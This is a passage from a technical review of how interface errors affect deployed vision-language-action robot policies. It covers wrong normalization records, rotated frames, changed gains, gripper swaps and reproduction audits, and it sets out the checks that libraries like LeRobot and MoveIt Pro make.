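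A reversed gripper cannot be the cause, since none of the wrong records changes the gripper value. Tai also tested the effect of gross errors on Goal, using two artificial corruptions. A record with permuted statistics had a mean drift of 0.305 and left 1 success out of 28. A shifted and rescaled record had a mean drift of 0.607 and left none. The Long record, which someone could load by accident, did nearly as much damage with a drift of 0.2.

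### Drift as a predictor of failure

For Goal, Tai pooled 336 replays (28 demonstrations, each with three wrong records at four blends per record) and sorted them by drift.

| Mean drift | Replays | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 70 | 28.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 103 | 48.5% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 112 | 73.2% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 37 | 94.6% |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 14 | 92.9% |

The correlation between drift and failure was 0.472. Within each wrong record it was between 0.41 and 0.50, so much of the overall figure reflects the fact that more of the same error causes more failures. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar record needs to rank different errors, which is harder, and drift does this poorly. On Goal, the Mixed record had the smallest drift but only 5 replays succeeded, while the Spatial record had a larger drift and 8 succeeded. A gap of three demonstrations could be chance. Chance is a less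 plausible explanation for the Spatial record's results on two different suites. Its drift was 0.151 on Goal and 0.158 on Object, yet 8 of 28 replays succeeded on Goal and none of 28 on Object.

Part of the reason is that drift measures only the size of an error. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) points out that a wrong record can also change the direction of a movement, because it shifts and stretches each axis differently. In the worked example from the previous section, an intended action of 0.01 becomes about −0.002, so the hand moves backward instead of forward even though the drift is tiny. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. In *DyQ-VLA* (2026), a study of VLAs that run at reduced numerical precision, researchers injected the same offset at different steps in two runs, and only one run recovered.

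These results support using drift to check a policy's identity, but they do not establish a safe threshold, meaning a drift below which failures are rare. Even in the group with the lowest drift, 20 of the 70 replays failed. A safe threshold might be lower, but the smallest blends have a mean drift of about 0.03, and there is no data between that and zero. A threshold found on Goal might also be wrong for Object. An identity check only needs to distinguish zero drift from nonzero drift, with an allowance for rounding. Tai found that direct decoding and the displacement formula agree to within 0.00000006, so the allowance can be very small.

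### Policies that can correct themselves

A replay is a harsh test because it cannot respond to what happens during the motion. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), which evaluated a replay-based method on 1,000 tasks, notes that the method cannot detect errors or adjust course once a trajectory begins. By contrast, a policy that sees the hand drifting left of the bowl might steer it back.

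Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark of hardware faults, and wanted to confirm that LIBERO's tasks remain solvable when the controller runs at the wrong rate. They replayed demonstrations with adjusted timing, and the replays failed even under mild changes. These failures did not show that the tasks were impossible, because a scripted controller that reads the arm's true position at every step solved most of the conditions. Across three kinds of fault, the scripted controller could not certify 30 cases as solvable, but at least one of the tested VLAs could do the task in 29 of them.

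The one closed-loop experiment on normalization records is in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026). Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues took a checkpoint of Pi0.5, the successor to Pi0, and replaced only the statistics used to decode its actions with statistics from scripted demonstrations of the same tasks. On three LIBERO-Object tasks, with the target object moved several centimeters from its usual place, success fell from 74% to 64%, from 93% to 46% and from 97% to 54%. These are large drops for a change that leaves the weights alone, but the effect was much smaller than in Tai's Object replays, none of which succeeded. The two studies used different records, so the comparison only suggests what feedback can correct.

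The same experiment gives further evidence against using drift to measure harm. The scripted demonstrations contained no rotation, so the new statistics turn every rotation output into zero, as the Austin BUDS record in Octo's file does. Ide and colleagues also tested this defect alone, keeping the original statistics for the other dimensions. On one task, performance fell by 69 points with this defect alone but by 48 with the complete set of wrong statistics, even though the complete set also distorts the translations, which can only increase the drift.

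### Five public policies and their evaluation settings

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, tested a wider range of changes on policies that observe and react. They used downloaded checkpoints of five VLAs without changing the weights. X-VLA outputs absolute hand poses in chunks of 30. Pi0.5, GR00T N1.7 and τ0-VLA output relative actions in chunks of 50, 16 and 10. OpenVLA outputs one relative action at a time and is the only one of the five without a wrist camera.

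The published success rates had to be reproduced before any hardware was changed, and the difficulty of doing so was itself a finding. Pi0.5's configuration file sets an execution horizon of 50 actions, but its documentation uses 10. The same checkpoint succeeded in 365 of 400 episodes with the stored setting and 391 with the documented one. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial depended on how the software seeds the random placement of fixtures. It was 68% with a new seed for every episode and 78% with the original authors' single sequence. Using their version of the physics simulator, which draws some textures differently, raised it to 88%. The published figure is 84.7%, and the paper mentions neither the seeding method nor the simulator version.

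Hwang and colleagues then varied eight settings together in 64 combinations, including image compression, cropping, numerical precision and the execution horizon. X-VLA's success ranged from 46.7% to 97.5%. The horizon had the largest effect, in opposite directions for the two policies tested. Cutting it to 5 actions lowered X-VLA's success by 24.9 points on average and raised Pi0.5's by 5.4. Ide and colleagues made the same cut for X-VLA, and its success fell by only about 5 points on Object and on Spatial. The larger figure averages runs in which other settings also changed, which may explain the difference. In both studies, Pi0.5 did better with a horizon of 10 than with its stored value of 50, so a manifest should record the value that the software actually uses.

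### Rotated frames and changed gains

Hwang and colleagues created the interface errors by rotating the robot's base frame about the vertical axis, so that a command to move forward also moved the hand sideways, and, separately, by changing the controller's gain. Each cell in the table shows the number of successes in 120 episodes spread over all four suites.

| Change | X-VLA | Pi0.5, horizon 50 | Pi0.5, horizon 10 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA | OpenVLA |
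|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 108 | 114 | 113 | 116 | 96 |
| Frame turned 5° | 114 | 90 | 109 | – | 110 | – |
| Frame turned 15° | 114 | 25 | 83 | 55 | 74 | 18 |
| Frame turned 30° | 109 | 3 | 29 | – | 7 | – |
| Gain halved | 117 | 23 | 109 | 104 | 115 | 82 |
| Gain raised by half | 115 | 44 | 114 | – | 115 | – |

X-VLA hardly noticed any of this. A simple model of an absolute target explains why. Let e be the vector from the hand to the target, and suppose the arm covers a fraction κ of it at each step. If the frame is off by an angle θ and the gain by a factor g, the distance shrinks at each step by the factor

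√(1 − 2κg cos θ + κ²g²).

With κ = 0.2 and no error, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 0.8, and the hand closes 99% of the distance in 21 steps. It takes 26 steps with the frame turned 30 degrees and 44 with half the gain. Both errors slow the hand, and the turned frame also curves its path, but the hand still arrives at the same place because each step starts from the remaining distance.

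This protection has limits. Cui and colleagues also found that X-VLA succeeded 96.8% of the time with rotated frames, against 97.6% without a fault, but in their setup the fault rotates the movement toward the target and leaves the target's coordinates correct. If the software instead read the coordinates in a frame turned by 15 degrees, a target half a meter from the base would shift by 13 centimeters, and the arm would consistently travel to the wrong place. *Reflective VLA* (2026) uses a fault of this second type to generate training data, adding a fixed error of up to 10 millimeters per axis to every absolute command. Absolute targets also depend more on accurate hand-pose readings. When Cui and colleagues added heavy noise to the reported hand pose, X-VLA's success rate fell to 77.7%, while no other model lost more than 4 percentage points.

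For relative actions, a short execution horizon does part of this job. If the gain is too low, the hand stops short of where the chunk should have taken it, but the next image shows that it is still some way from the bowl, and the policy continues. At half gain, Pi0.5 failed in most episodes with a horizon of 50, where the next image comes only after two and a half seconds, but succeeded in 109 episodes with a horizon of 10.

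Frequent observation helps much less with a turned frame than with a wrong gain. OpenVLA receives a new image before every action, yet it kept only 18 of its 96 successes when the frame was turned 15 degrees, compared with 82 when the gain was halved. This is probably because a wrong gain changes the hand's speed but leaves it on roughly the planned path, whereas a turned frame pushes it sideways at every step, including the last ones before the fingers close.

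Cui and colleagues tested nine VLAs with similar faults and largely agree. Their Pi0.5, which observed after every 5 actions, succeeded in 67% of episodes with the frame turned by 15 degrees, close to the 69% that Hwang and colleagues measured with a horizon of 10. In their harshest conditions, two faults that cause similar drift had very different effects on success. A gain error of 50% displaces each command by half its length, before any clipping, and a frame turned by 25 degrees displaces it by at most 43%. Pi0.5 succeeded in 83% of episodes with the gain error and 34% with the turned frame. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that executes chunks of 8 actions, the figures were 76.5% and 14.5%.

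Frequent observation also helps with timing errors. Cui and colleagues slowed the controller from 20 commands per second to 5, which gives the arm four times as long to act on each command. In one replayed chunk, the hand traveled 17.4 centimeters instead of 4.8. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 10% of normal. Allowing it four times as much simulated time to finish raised the rate to only 21% of normal, while letting it observe at the original interval of 0.4 seconds raised the rate to 80% of normal.

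### A new gripper on the same policy

Some hardware changes leave every entry in the action metadata correct. Hwang and colleagues replaced the Panda arm's gripper with models of three industrial grippers. A scripted grasp could lift the bowl with each of them, but no policy succeeded in more than 30 of 120 attempts with any of them, and X-VLA fell from 116 successes to 5 or fewer. Replacing the arm and keeping the gripper lowered success far less. With a UR5e arm, the four policies with wrist cameras kept at least 81% of their successes, though OpenVLA kept only 37 of 96.

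Under Tai's definition, the policy with the new gripper is executable-equivalent to the policy with the old gripper, because it would issue the same commands after the same history of observations. An identity check on the interface could therefore pass on a robot that almost never completes its task. The proposed manifest records the gripper's open-and-close convention, and adding its make and model would be sensible.

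Swapping the gripper changes both the wrist camera's view and the mechanics of grasping. To separate the two effects, Hwang and colleagues simulated a gripper with the appearance of one product and the mechanics of another. The table gives successes in 100 LIBERO-Spatial episodes for the Panda gripper and the OnRobot 2FG7.

| Appearance | Physics | X-VLA | Pi0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
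| Panda | Panda | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| 2FG7 | 2FG7 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 2FG7 | Panda | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| Panda | 2FG7 | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |

The new appearance alone caused almost total failure for X-VLA and Pi0.5. GR00T and τ0-VLA coped better with the appearance and worse with the physics. The 2FG7 is 42 millimeters longer, so switching to its physics also moves the wrist camera away from the object at the moment of grasping, and part of the loss attributed to physics may be visual.

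Hwang and colleagues set a rule in advance for choosing a remedy from the diagnosis. If appearance does more harm, the rule is to paint the Panda's fingers into the wrist image. If physics does, the rule is to move the wrist camera closer to the fingers, align the starting position and rescale the reported gripper opening. The rule picked the better remedy for all 12 pairs of policy and gripper. Repainting raised X-VLA from 0 to 75 successes in 100 with one gripper, but no remedy restored the original performance.

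Repeating the diagnosis for four of the pairs reversed one result, but the better remedy for that pair stayed the same. The pair's original difference was only 27 successes against 25. When only a few episodes can be run, trying both remedies directly seems better than running the diagnosis. In resamples of 40 episodes, a direct comparison agreed with the full data 97% of the time, while the diagnosis agreed with its own full-data result 88% of the time. The repainting also relies on depth and outline data, which a simulator provides but a real wrist camera does not.

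### Six probe motions

For turned frames and wrong gains, Hwang and colleagues propose a correction called response matching, which needs neither retraining nor task attempts. The robot makes six short motions from the same starting pose, one in each direction along each of the three axes. The size of each command is one standard deviation of the training actions on that axis, and the robot holds it for 10 steps. A least-squares fit then gives the matrix M that best predicts the hand's displacement Δp from the command c:

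Δp ≈ Mc.

Because the probes come in opposite pairs, the fit is easy to do by hand. Each column of M is the displacement from the positive probe minus the displacement from the negative one, divided by twice the size of the command. The same six motions on the training robot give a matrix M₀. A command a moves the training robot by M₀a, so the new robot needs a command Ca for which MCa = M₀a. The correction is therefore

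C = M⁻¹M₀.

If the new robot's frame is turned 15 degrees to the left, C turns each command 15 degrees to the right. If the new robot moves half as far, C doubles the command. The method applies only the part of C that describes a turn to the hand's rotations, so for those it corrects a wrong frame but not a wrong gain.

The probes measured turns of 5, 10, 15 and 30 degrees as 4.5, 9.5, 14.5 and 29.7 degrees. At 15 degrees, the correction raised the number of successes from 25 to 110 for Pi0.5, from 55 to 113 for GR00T, from 74 to 114 for τ0-VLA and from 18 to 87 for OpenVLA. Inverting the known angle exactly gave 108, 110, 116 and 97 successes, in the same order, so the correction has little room to improve, except perhaps for OpenVLA.

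Gain errors were harder to correct. At half gain, response matching raised Pi0.5's successes from 23 to 80 with its 50-action horizon, while shortening the horizon to 10 raised them to 109 without any calibration. Response matching may have fallen short because it leaves rotations at half strength or because doubled translations can exceed the controller's limit. Combining the two methods gave 117 successes.

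Probing requires the robot to move before anyone knows how it will respond, so it is not a static check. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and *RESETTLE*'s calibration, each probe would move the hand about 3 centimeters, possibly in the wrong direction, so the space around the hand has to be clear. The method also requires M₀, and a laboratory that has only downloaded a checkpoint may not have the training robot to measure it on. Hwang and colleagues have tried the method only in simulation.

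The probes cover a part of the interface that ExecSpec does not. A flipped sign, two swapped translation axes, a wrong unit or a rotated frame would each appear in M, regardless of what is in the configuration files. But the probe commands are already in physical units, so they skip the unnormalization step and would not reveal a wrong normalization record. Checking the whole path from network output to motion therefore requires both the probes and ExecSpec.

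### Image-encoder shift

The other diagnostic of Hwang and colleagues concerns what the policy sees. It requires images from the new setup but no robot motion, so it can count as a static check once the cameras are in place. The policy's own vision encoder converts the first image of an episode into feature vectors, and averaging these gives one vector f for each camera. For 20 pairs of images from the training setup and the new one, matched by task and starting state, the encoder shift is the average of

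1 − cos(f_new, f_training).

It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the encoder's output for the new images differs more from its output for the familiar ones.

Hwang and colleagues computed the shift for dozens of altered setups and compared it with the change in success. For the wrist camera, the rank correlation was −0.76 for X-VLA and between −0.54 and −0.61 for Pi0.5, GR00T and τ0-VLA, so larger shifts tended to go with larger drops in success. The shift for the external camera was much less informative, and the correlation was 0.02 for OpenVLA, which has only that camera.

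The shift predicts drops well enough to decide which setups to test first, but not well enough for a pass-or-fail decision. For X-VLA, a threshold on the shift, fitted to the other setups, correctly predicted whether a setup would cause a significant drop 87% of the time, compared with 79% for always guessing the more common outcome. For the other four policies, always guessing the more common outcome was more accurate than using the shift. For Pi0.5, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the shift.

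The measure misses failures with a physical cause. GR00T failed when the gripper had the physics of the 2FG7 and the appearance of the Panda gripper, although its wrist images shifted by only 0.002. They shifted by 0.004 with the new UR5e arm, and GR00T did well. A turned frame or a wrong gain is even harder to detect this way, because neither changes the image before the first command, when the arm has not yet moved.

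## Reproduction audits and the checks deployment software makes

The experiments so far put errors into working systems on purpose. Engineers also make such errors by accident when they connect a published model to new software. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded the effects of their own mistakes and presented a shared test program for VLAs. The program runs the model in one process and the simulator in another. An engineer connects each model and each benchmark only once, instead of writing new code for every pair.

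### Errors made while reproducing published scores

To validate the program, Choi and colleagues tried to reproduce the published scores of six VLA codebases on three simulated benchmarks: LIBERO; CALVIN, which counts how many consecutive instructions the robot completes; and SimplerEnv, which imitates two real robot setups. Public checkpoints existed for 11 of the 18 codebase-benchmark pairs. On LIBERO, five codebases came within 0.8 percentage points of their published scores, and the sixth, GR00T N1.6, fell 2.1 points short. The gaps on SimplerEnv were larger, at 1, 6 and 8 points.

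Getting this close took a lot of debugging. The table lists the errors that Choi and colleagues report and the minimum a schema would need to contain to catch each one. Here, a schema is a machine-readable description of a policy's inputs and outputs that software compares with what it receives.

| Error | Effect on success | Schema entry needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot state read from the wrong source (X-VLA, LIBERO) | 97.8% to 42% | Exact source of the state |
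| Absolute and relative actions confused | 0% | Action convention |
| Different rotation convention (OpenVLA-OFT) | LIBERO-Goal 97% to 83%, LIBERO-Long 95% to 56% | Range of the rotation angle |
| Center crop left out (OpenVLA) | About 3 points lower | Crop size |
| Hand pose missing from the input (GR00T, SimplerEnv) | 30–55% to 0% | List of required inputs |

The missing hand pose is the easiest to catch. GR00T takes it as an input, but only an internal version of the simulator supplied it, and the official SimplerEnv does not. A startup check for required fields would have stopped the run before the first episode. Catching the confusion between absolute and relative actions requires only one more word in the schema, provided both sides declare it. Choi and colleagues say the two conventions cannot be told apart from the data alone. That is true of a single seven-number vector, but recordings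 that include the arm's pose contain more information.

The schema would have to name the source of the robot state, because an entry such as "hand pose, float32" could fit both the right source and the wrong one.

An even more careful schema would still not catch the rotation error. Robot software often stores an orientation as a quaternion, four numbers (w, x, y, z) with w = cos(θ/2) for a turn of θ. Reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The software converts the quaternion to three numbers by multiplying the axis of the turn by θ. OpenVLA-OFT's code allows θ to run from 0 to 360 degrees. Choi and colleagues' first version reversed the signs whenever w was negative, which keeps θ at or below 180 degrees. A turn of 190 degrees then becomes a turn of 170 degrees about the opposite axis, and the value along the original axis changes from 3.32 to −2.97 radians. Both values describe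 the same orientation correctly, but the network was trained on only one of them.

If the hand's third axis runs along the fingers, a gripper that points straight down has turned about 180 degrees, which is where the conventions differ. A tabletop robot therefore works close to that angle most of the time. A schema entry reading "axis-angle, radians" would be true of both versions.

OpenVLA's code keeps the central part of each image, at a scale of 0.9, but its paper does not mention the crop. A schema helps only if its author remembers to include the crop. A 3-point loss would show on LIBERO, where 2,000 episodes give a standard error of about 1 point at OpenVLA's success rate. It would be hard to see on SimplerEnv, which has 24 episodes for each of four tasks and a standard error of about 5 points. The remaining 6-point gap for one codebase, DB-CogACT, could therefore be due to chance or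 to an error nobody has found.

Choi and colleagues found all five errors by comparing intermediate values with the original code. An engineer can use the same method before any rollout by giving both programs one recorded observation and comparing the processed image, the state vector and the decoded action in turn. The first value that differs shows where the error is. An observation with a positive w would not reveal the difference between the two rotation conversions, because both would leave it unchanged. The method also needs original code that runs, which was a problem with GR00T because parts were missing. After Choi and colleagues rebuilt them, GR00T's success rate rose from 0% to 59.7%, still 8 points below the published figure.

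These results show how large an effect an error can have, but not how often people make such errors. They come from one team's mistakes on systems it chose from those with a public checkpoint. The program supports 14 benchmarks, but only these three have gone through the comparison. Choi and colleagues plan to extend the work to real robots.

### A correctly shaped action that misleads

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, released 90 simulated manipulation tasks, most of which test memory. Each stored action is seven numbers between −1 and 1, as in LIBERO. The values for the hand's translation and rotation are relative, with zero meaning "no change". The gripper value does not work this way, though the control mode's name, `pd_ee_delta_pose`, could reasonably lead a reader to expect it to.

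The gripper value g sets an absolute target for each finger, between −0.01 and 0.04 meters:

finger position = 0.015 + 0.025g

A stored zero therefore sends each finger to 15 millimeters, which leaves a gap of 30 millimeters. If the gripper is holding a bowl by its rim, the bowl falls. The value for fully closed fingers is −0.6, and any lower value commands the fingers to close further than they can, which produces a firm grip.

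Cherepanov and colleagues point out that a policy has to predict the current gripper width to leave the gripper unchanged. Copying that width from the robot state introduces another error, because the state gives the sum of the two finger positions in meters, while the action sets the position of one finger. If the gap is 3 centimeters, the state reads 0.03 but the correct target is 0.015, and software that used 0.03 would open the gap to 6 centimeters.

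Stored rotation values have the opposite sign from the rotations they command. The controller multiplies them by the lower bound of their range, so a stored +1 commands −0.1 radians, whereas a stored +1 for translation commands +10 centimeters. Replaying the actions through the same controller still works, but anyone who converts them to physical units without reversing the sign, for instance to compute drift in degrees, will get the direction of rotation wrong even though the size is correct.

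Cherepanov and colleagues document all of this in their appendix. Every one of these misreadings would pass automatic checks on the number of values, their type and their range. Descriptions stored with the data can also be unreliable. One description, which the dataset builder took from a template, implies that demonstrations have a reward of 1 on the final step, but the stored rewards vary at every step.

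Checking only for missing inputs does not catch extra ones. When the benchmark runs live, each observation includes two diagnostic fields besides the images and robot state. On six of the memory tasks, one of these fields contains the answer the policy is supposed to remember. Cherepanov and colleagues advise discarding any result on those tasks from a policy that received the field.

### Tai's deployment manifest

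Tai's proposed manifest has nine fields for every policy and five more for policies that produce tokens or chunks. Tai's verifier covers one field, the quantile statistics. Tai expects that some of the others could have similar certificates and that the rest need a simulator or hardware. The table sorts all 14 fields by the simplest check that gives useful evidence.

| Manifest field | Check | What to do |
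|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | Equality | Recompute it from the file |
| Unnormalization key | Equality | Compare the names |
| Normalization mask | Equality | Compare entry by entry |
| Action dimensionality | Equality | Compare the number of values |
| Absolute or relative actions | Equality | Compare the declarations |
| Chunk-execution convention | Equality | Compare chunk length, execution horizon and blending |
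| Statistics-record hash | Equality, then calculation | If the hashes differ, compute the displacement |
| Action hold duration | Calculation | Multiply controller ticks per action by the tick length |
| Token-to-action decoding | Calculation | Decode every token with both programs |
| Image preprocessing | Calculation | Process a stored image with both programs and compare pixels |
| Proprioceptive fields (the robot's measured state) | Calculation, then running | Convert recorded states with both programs, then read the live state in a known pose |
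| Control frequency | Equality, then running | Compare the set rate with the training rate, then measure the rate achieved |
| Gripper convention | Equality, then running | Compare the declarations, then open and close the gripper once |
| Camera orientation | Running | Compare a live image with a training image |

Most of the manifest can be checked without moving the robot, and the cameras can be checked with the arm switched off. The gripper also needs a physical test, because the manifest and the deployment can both define 1 as the close command when the installed gripper opens on 1.

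Several manifest fields need more detail than their names suggest. Hugging Face's *Action Representations* divides what Tai calls relative actions into two conventions. In a relative trajectory, every action in a chunk is measured from the pose at the start of the chunk, while in a delta sequence, each action is measured from the previous one. A chunk that moves the hand forward 1 millimeter per step for 50 steps is written as 1, 2, 3, up to 50 in the first convention and as 1 repeated 50 times in the second. Software that read the trajectory as deltas would command a total of 1,275 millimeters instead of 50. A manifest that labels actions only "absolute" or "relative" would not distinguish the two conventions.

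Tai's list also leaves out the frame of reference and the controller's scale and gains. Hwang and colleagues' results with rotated frames and changed gains show that the list should include them. Tai's general rule covers them, but an engineer who filled in only the listed fields would miss them.

### What LeRobot and similar libraries enforce

Tai notes that OpenVLA-style tools, openpi (the software released with Pi0) and LeRobot (Hugging Face's robot-learning library) expose the normalization key or the statistics as deployment settings. The setting is easy to leave implicit. In the simplified OpenVLA server that Choi and colleagues print, the call that produces an action doesn't specify a key, so a default determines which record of statistics is used.

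Older LeRobot models stored their normalization statistics among the weights. According to Hugging Face, LeRobot's migration script extracts the statistics into separate processing files and removes the normalization layers from the model. A hash of the weights therefore no longer covers the statistics, which makes Tai's separate hash more necessary. The example code for migrated models takes its statistics from whatever dataset the caller has loaded.

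Some of LeRobot's checks stop the program. LeRobot raises an error if the dataset lacks an input that the policy's configuration requires. According to Hugging Face's documentation, when someone loads a saved processing pipeline with changed settings, LeRobot checks that every change took effect, which catches misspelled names. Loading a model in the old format always raises an error and prints the migration command.

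These checks cover names and formats, so they give little protection against values with the wrong meaning. *Adding a Policy*, Hugging Face's guide for developers, calls these processing steps the most common source of reproducibility trouble. It warns that a wrong normalization method will run "without erroring, yet silently wreck results". The guide also defines a function, `validate_features`, that checks whether a policy has the inputs and outputs it needs. LeRobot's base class does not call it, so the check happens only if each policy's author adds the call.

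Missing statistics may not stop the program either. In a sample normalizer from Hugging Face, the constructor replaces them with an empty record and continues. A user can also explicitly declare a camera slot empty, and the policy fills it with a masked placeholder, according to Hugging Face. That is reasonable for a model with three slots on a robot with two cameras, but it means a complete set of inputs does not prove that every slot has a camera.

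Other requirements exist only as advice. Hugging Face tells users that the camera configuration must match the one used to record the data. It lists a default control rate of 30 steps per second for running a policy on a robot, but does not describe comparing this rate with the training rate. Using this default with a policy trained at 10 steps per second would reproduce the mismatch that chenjason7026 described for GR00T.

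A stored pipeline can also differ from the one that runs. *Add relative action processor steps* (HaomingSong) adds two conversion steps to the published Pi0 checkpoint, both switched off, so that users can turn on relative actions with a setting. Two deployments can therefore start from identical files but use different action conventions. As with the execution horizon, the manifest should record the settings in use.

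Other libraries' checks have similar limits. PyTorch's *validate_vla_tensordict* describes a check that the expected fields are present and the actions are finite numbers, and calls it "intentionally permissive". OpenTau, a library for training VLAs, checks slightly more. Some of its checkpoints hold separate weights for each combination of robot type and control mode, and its source code raises an error if it cannot match these to the policy. The tool in FastCrest's *Pre-flight validation* comes closest to Choi and colleagues' method. It compares a model exported for deployment with the original, which catches errors in the export but not in the original. It also detects a wrong action dimension or image size, and can run on every proposed code change.

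### MoveIt Pro's conditions for running a policy

MoveIt Pro, commercial robot-control software from PickNik, places more checks between the model and the arm. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior* documents how it responds to different problems:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Speed control set below 100% | Fails before the robot moves |
| No image from a required camera within 5 seconds | Fails before the first chunk |
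| Missing or extra joint in a chunk | Rejects the chunk |
| Joint position, speed or acceleration over its limit | Rejects the chunk |
| Predicted collision with the robot itself or a known object | Rejects the chunk |
| Step length different from training | Warns and continues |
| Cameras in the wrong slots, or red and blue swapped | None |

PickNik's reason for the speed condition is that a policy runs at the speed of its training data. The condition may seem backward because slowing a robot down usually makes it safer.

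The limit checks happen as each chunk arrives, so for most of a run they are monitoring rather than static checks. They can still expose a wrong convention if it causes motion that exceeds the limits. MoveIt Pro expects absolute joint angles. If a joint is at 1.5 radians and the software mistakes a relative step of 0.02 for an absolute target, the joint would have to travel 1.48 radians in a tenth of a second. That is far above the speed limit of an ordinary arm, so MoveIt Pro should reject the chunk. Smaller errors can pass. Playing a 10-step-per-second policy at MoveIt Pro's default of 20 doubles every joint speed, but a slow movement may still stay within its limits, and the user then gets only the warning.

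The check on joint names can miss an error in joint order. PickNik advises developers to copy the list of names from the request into the reply, so the names match even if the network produces its values in a different order. PickNik's example server has a better safeguard, because it compares the robot's joints with those recorded at training and refuses a mismatch. If no names were recorded, it matches joints by their position in the list and logs a warning.

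Grippers have the least protection. If a gripper uses the standard gripper interface, MoveIt Pro only keeps its target within the mechanical range and skips the limit, collision, force and continuity checks it applies to the arm. PickNik warns that a policy can open such a gripper while it holds something. A stored zero would do this if it meant what it means in MIKASA-Robo-VLA, and the range check would allow it because 15 millimeters is well within the range.

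MoveIt Pro supports Tai's identity check more strongly. An engineer can query PickNik's example server for the checkpoint's exact revision and a SHA-256 hash of the serving configuration without moving the robot. A Hugging Face revision identifies every file in the repository, so it also covers statistics stored beside the weights. If the checkpoint is in a local folder, the revision is empty and the engineer has to compute hashes separately. PickNik notes that this status check does not test the model's actions.

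PickNik also recommends calling the policy once before any motion, with real camera images and joint positions. The engineer checks the number of steps, the joint names and whether all values are finite. According to PickNik, this finds nearly every wiring mistake in seconds. Comparing the returned actions with those of the original software, as Choi and colleagues did, would also check whether the values are correct, with little extra work.

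### Reports from deployed robots

No published field study appears to measure how often interface errors reach robots in everyday use. The closest evidence comes from companies' support pages, which list causes but give no counts. FastCrest calls a faulty model export the most common reason a robot does "something subtly wrong" after working in training. FastCrest sells a product that finds this fault, so its claim needs independent evidence.

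NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to confirm that the gripper camera and the external camera are not swapped, which the operator has to check by eye. It suggests recalibrating the arm if a grasp is always off by the same amount. A wrong normalization record can also add a constant offset to each command, which recalibration would not fix.

VideoSDK, which makes software for remote robot control, describes a similar fault in a pair of identical arms, one moved by a person and the other copying it. If an arm moves incorrectly, the company says, the cause is "almost always" the wrong calibration file. The file's numbers look plausible, and it passes the schema check because both arms have the same joint names. VideoSDK recommends running a function that checks the calibration against the connected arm.

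## Inferring what actions mean from recorded motion

The checks described so far compare a deployment with a trusted record, but many robot datasets have no such record. *ABot-M0* (2026), which combined six public collections to train a VLA, reports that datasets often leave unspecified whether a number encodes translation, rotation or the gripper. The length of an action vector is not enough to identify what its numbers mean. *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) lists one dataset whose seven numbers are joint velocities, a gripper command and a signal that ends the episode, and another whose seven numbers are a change of hand pose and a gripper position. Knowing which robot was used is not enough either, because the same arm can be recorded in different ways. The training data of *REKI* (2026), another VLA, include some recordings of the Franka Panda arm as hand-pose changes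 and others as joint angles.

Most recordings also contain the robot's measured state at every step. Since the actions caused the motion, the recorded motion rules out some interpretations of the actions.

### Two small logs

Suppose a log contains these three steps along the forward axis:

| Step | Logged command | Measured movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.55 cm |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.33 cm |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.22 cm |

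Each movement is the command multiplied by −1.1 centimeters. No positive scale fits any row, so the command and the position reading must have opposite signs. Such reversals occur in practice. *REKI*, for example, had to correct a reversed elbow joint in InternData, a public dataset.

The log alone cannot show which of the two columns has the wrong sign, because reversing the position readings would explain the numbers just as well. A third source of evidence can settle the question. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) used the camera on a handheld recording device to check the device's axes, correlating pose changes with image motion on 24,618 pairs of adjacent frames. The assignment of axes was the same for all 12 tasks in the sample.

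In a second log, the hand only moves diagonally. The command (0.4, 0.4) moves it 0.44 centimeters forward and 0.44 sideways, and (−0.2, −0.2) moves it back half as far. The first number could control forward motion and the second sideways motion, or the other way round, and both conventions predict every row perfectly. More of these diagonal steps would not show which convention is correct, but a single command of (0.4, 0) would.

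Scale is ambiguous even in a log with varied motion. The measured movement is the command times the controller's scale times the fraction of each step that the arm completes before the next command, so the log determines only the product of the scale and that fraction. For example, a movement of 1.1 centimeters per unit of command could come from a 5-centimeter scale and an arm that completes 22% of each step, or from a 1.1-centimeter scale and an arm that completes every step.

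### Absolute and relative targets

Choi and colleagues' warning that nobody can tell absolute from relative actions by looking at the data holds for the action vectors alone. A log also contains the states, which sometimes settle the question, as an example from Hugging Face shows. A joint starts at 45 degrees and moves through 46, 47.5 and 49 to 50 degrees, and three conventions write this motion differently:

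| Convention | Logged actions | What each action equals |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 46, 47.5, 49, 50 | Next angle |
| Relative to the start of the chunk | 1, 2.5, 4, 5 | Next angle minus 45 |
| Delta | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | Next angle minus the previous one |

The measured angles are needed to rule out reading the list 1, 2.5, 4, 5 as an absolute path near zero. Under that reading, the joint would have to jump from 45 degrees to 1, and the log contains no such jump.

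Some recorded motions fit more than one action convention. If the joint starts at zero, absolute and relative actions are the same numbers. If each chunk has only one action, relative and delta actions are the same. If the arm barely moves, a constant offset makes almost any convention fit.

Recorded states and actions can also share an error that cancels when they are compared. If a joint sensor reads 2 degrees too high, the log records 47 for a true angle of 45 and 48 for a true target of 46. The difference is still 1, so the log looks consistent, but on a correctly calibrated robot the same numbers describe a different pose. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned Pi0.5 failed all 30 trials on a robot whose joint zeros differed from those of the robot that had collected the data. The paper recommends checking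 the joint readings at a standard pose before deployment, which adds a measurement from outside the log.

### Consistency checks on training data

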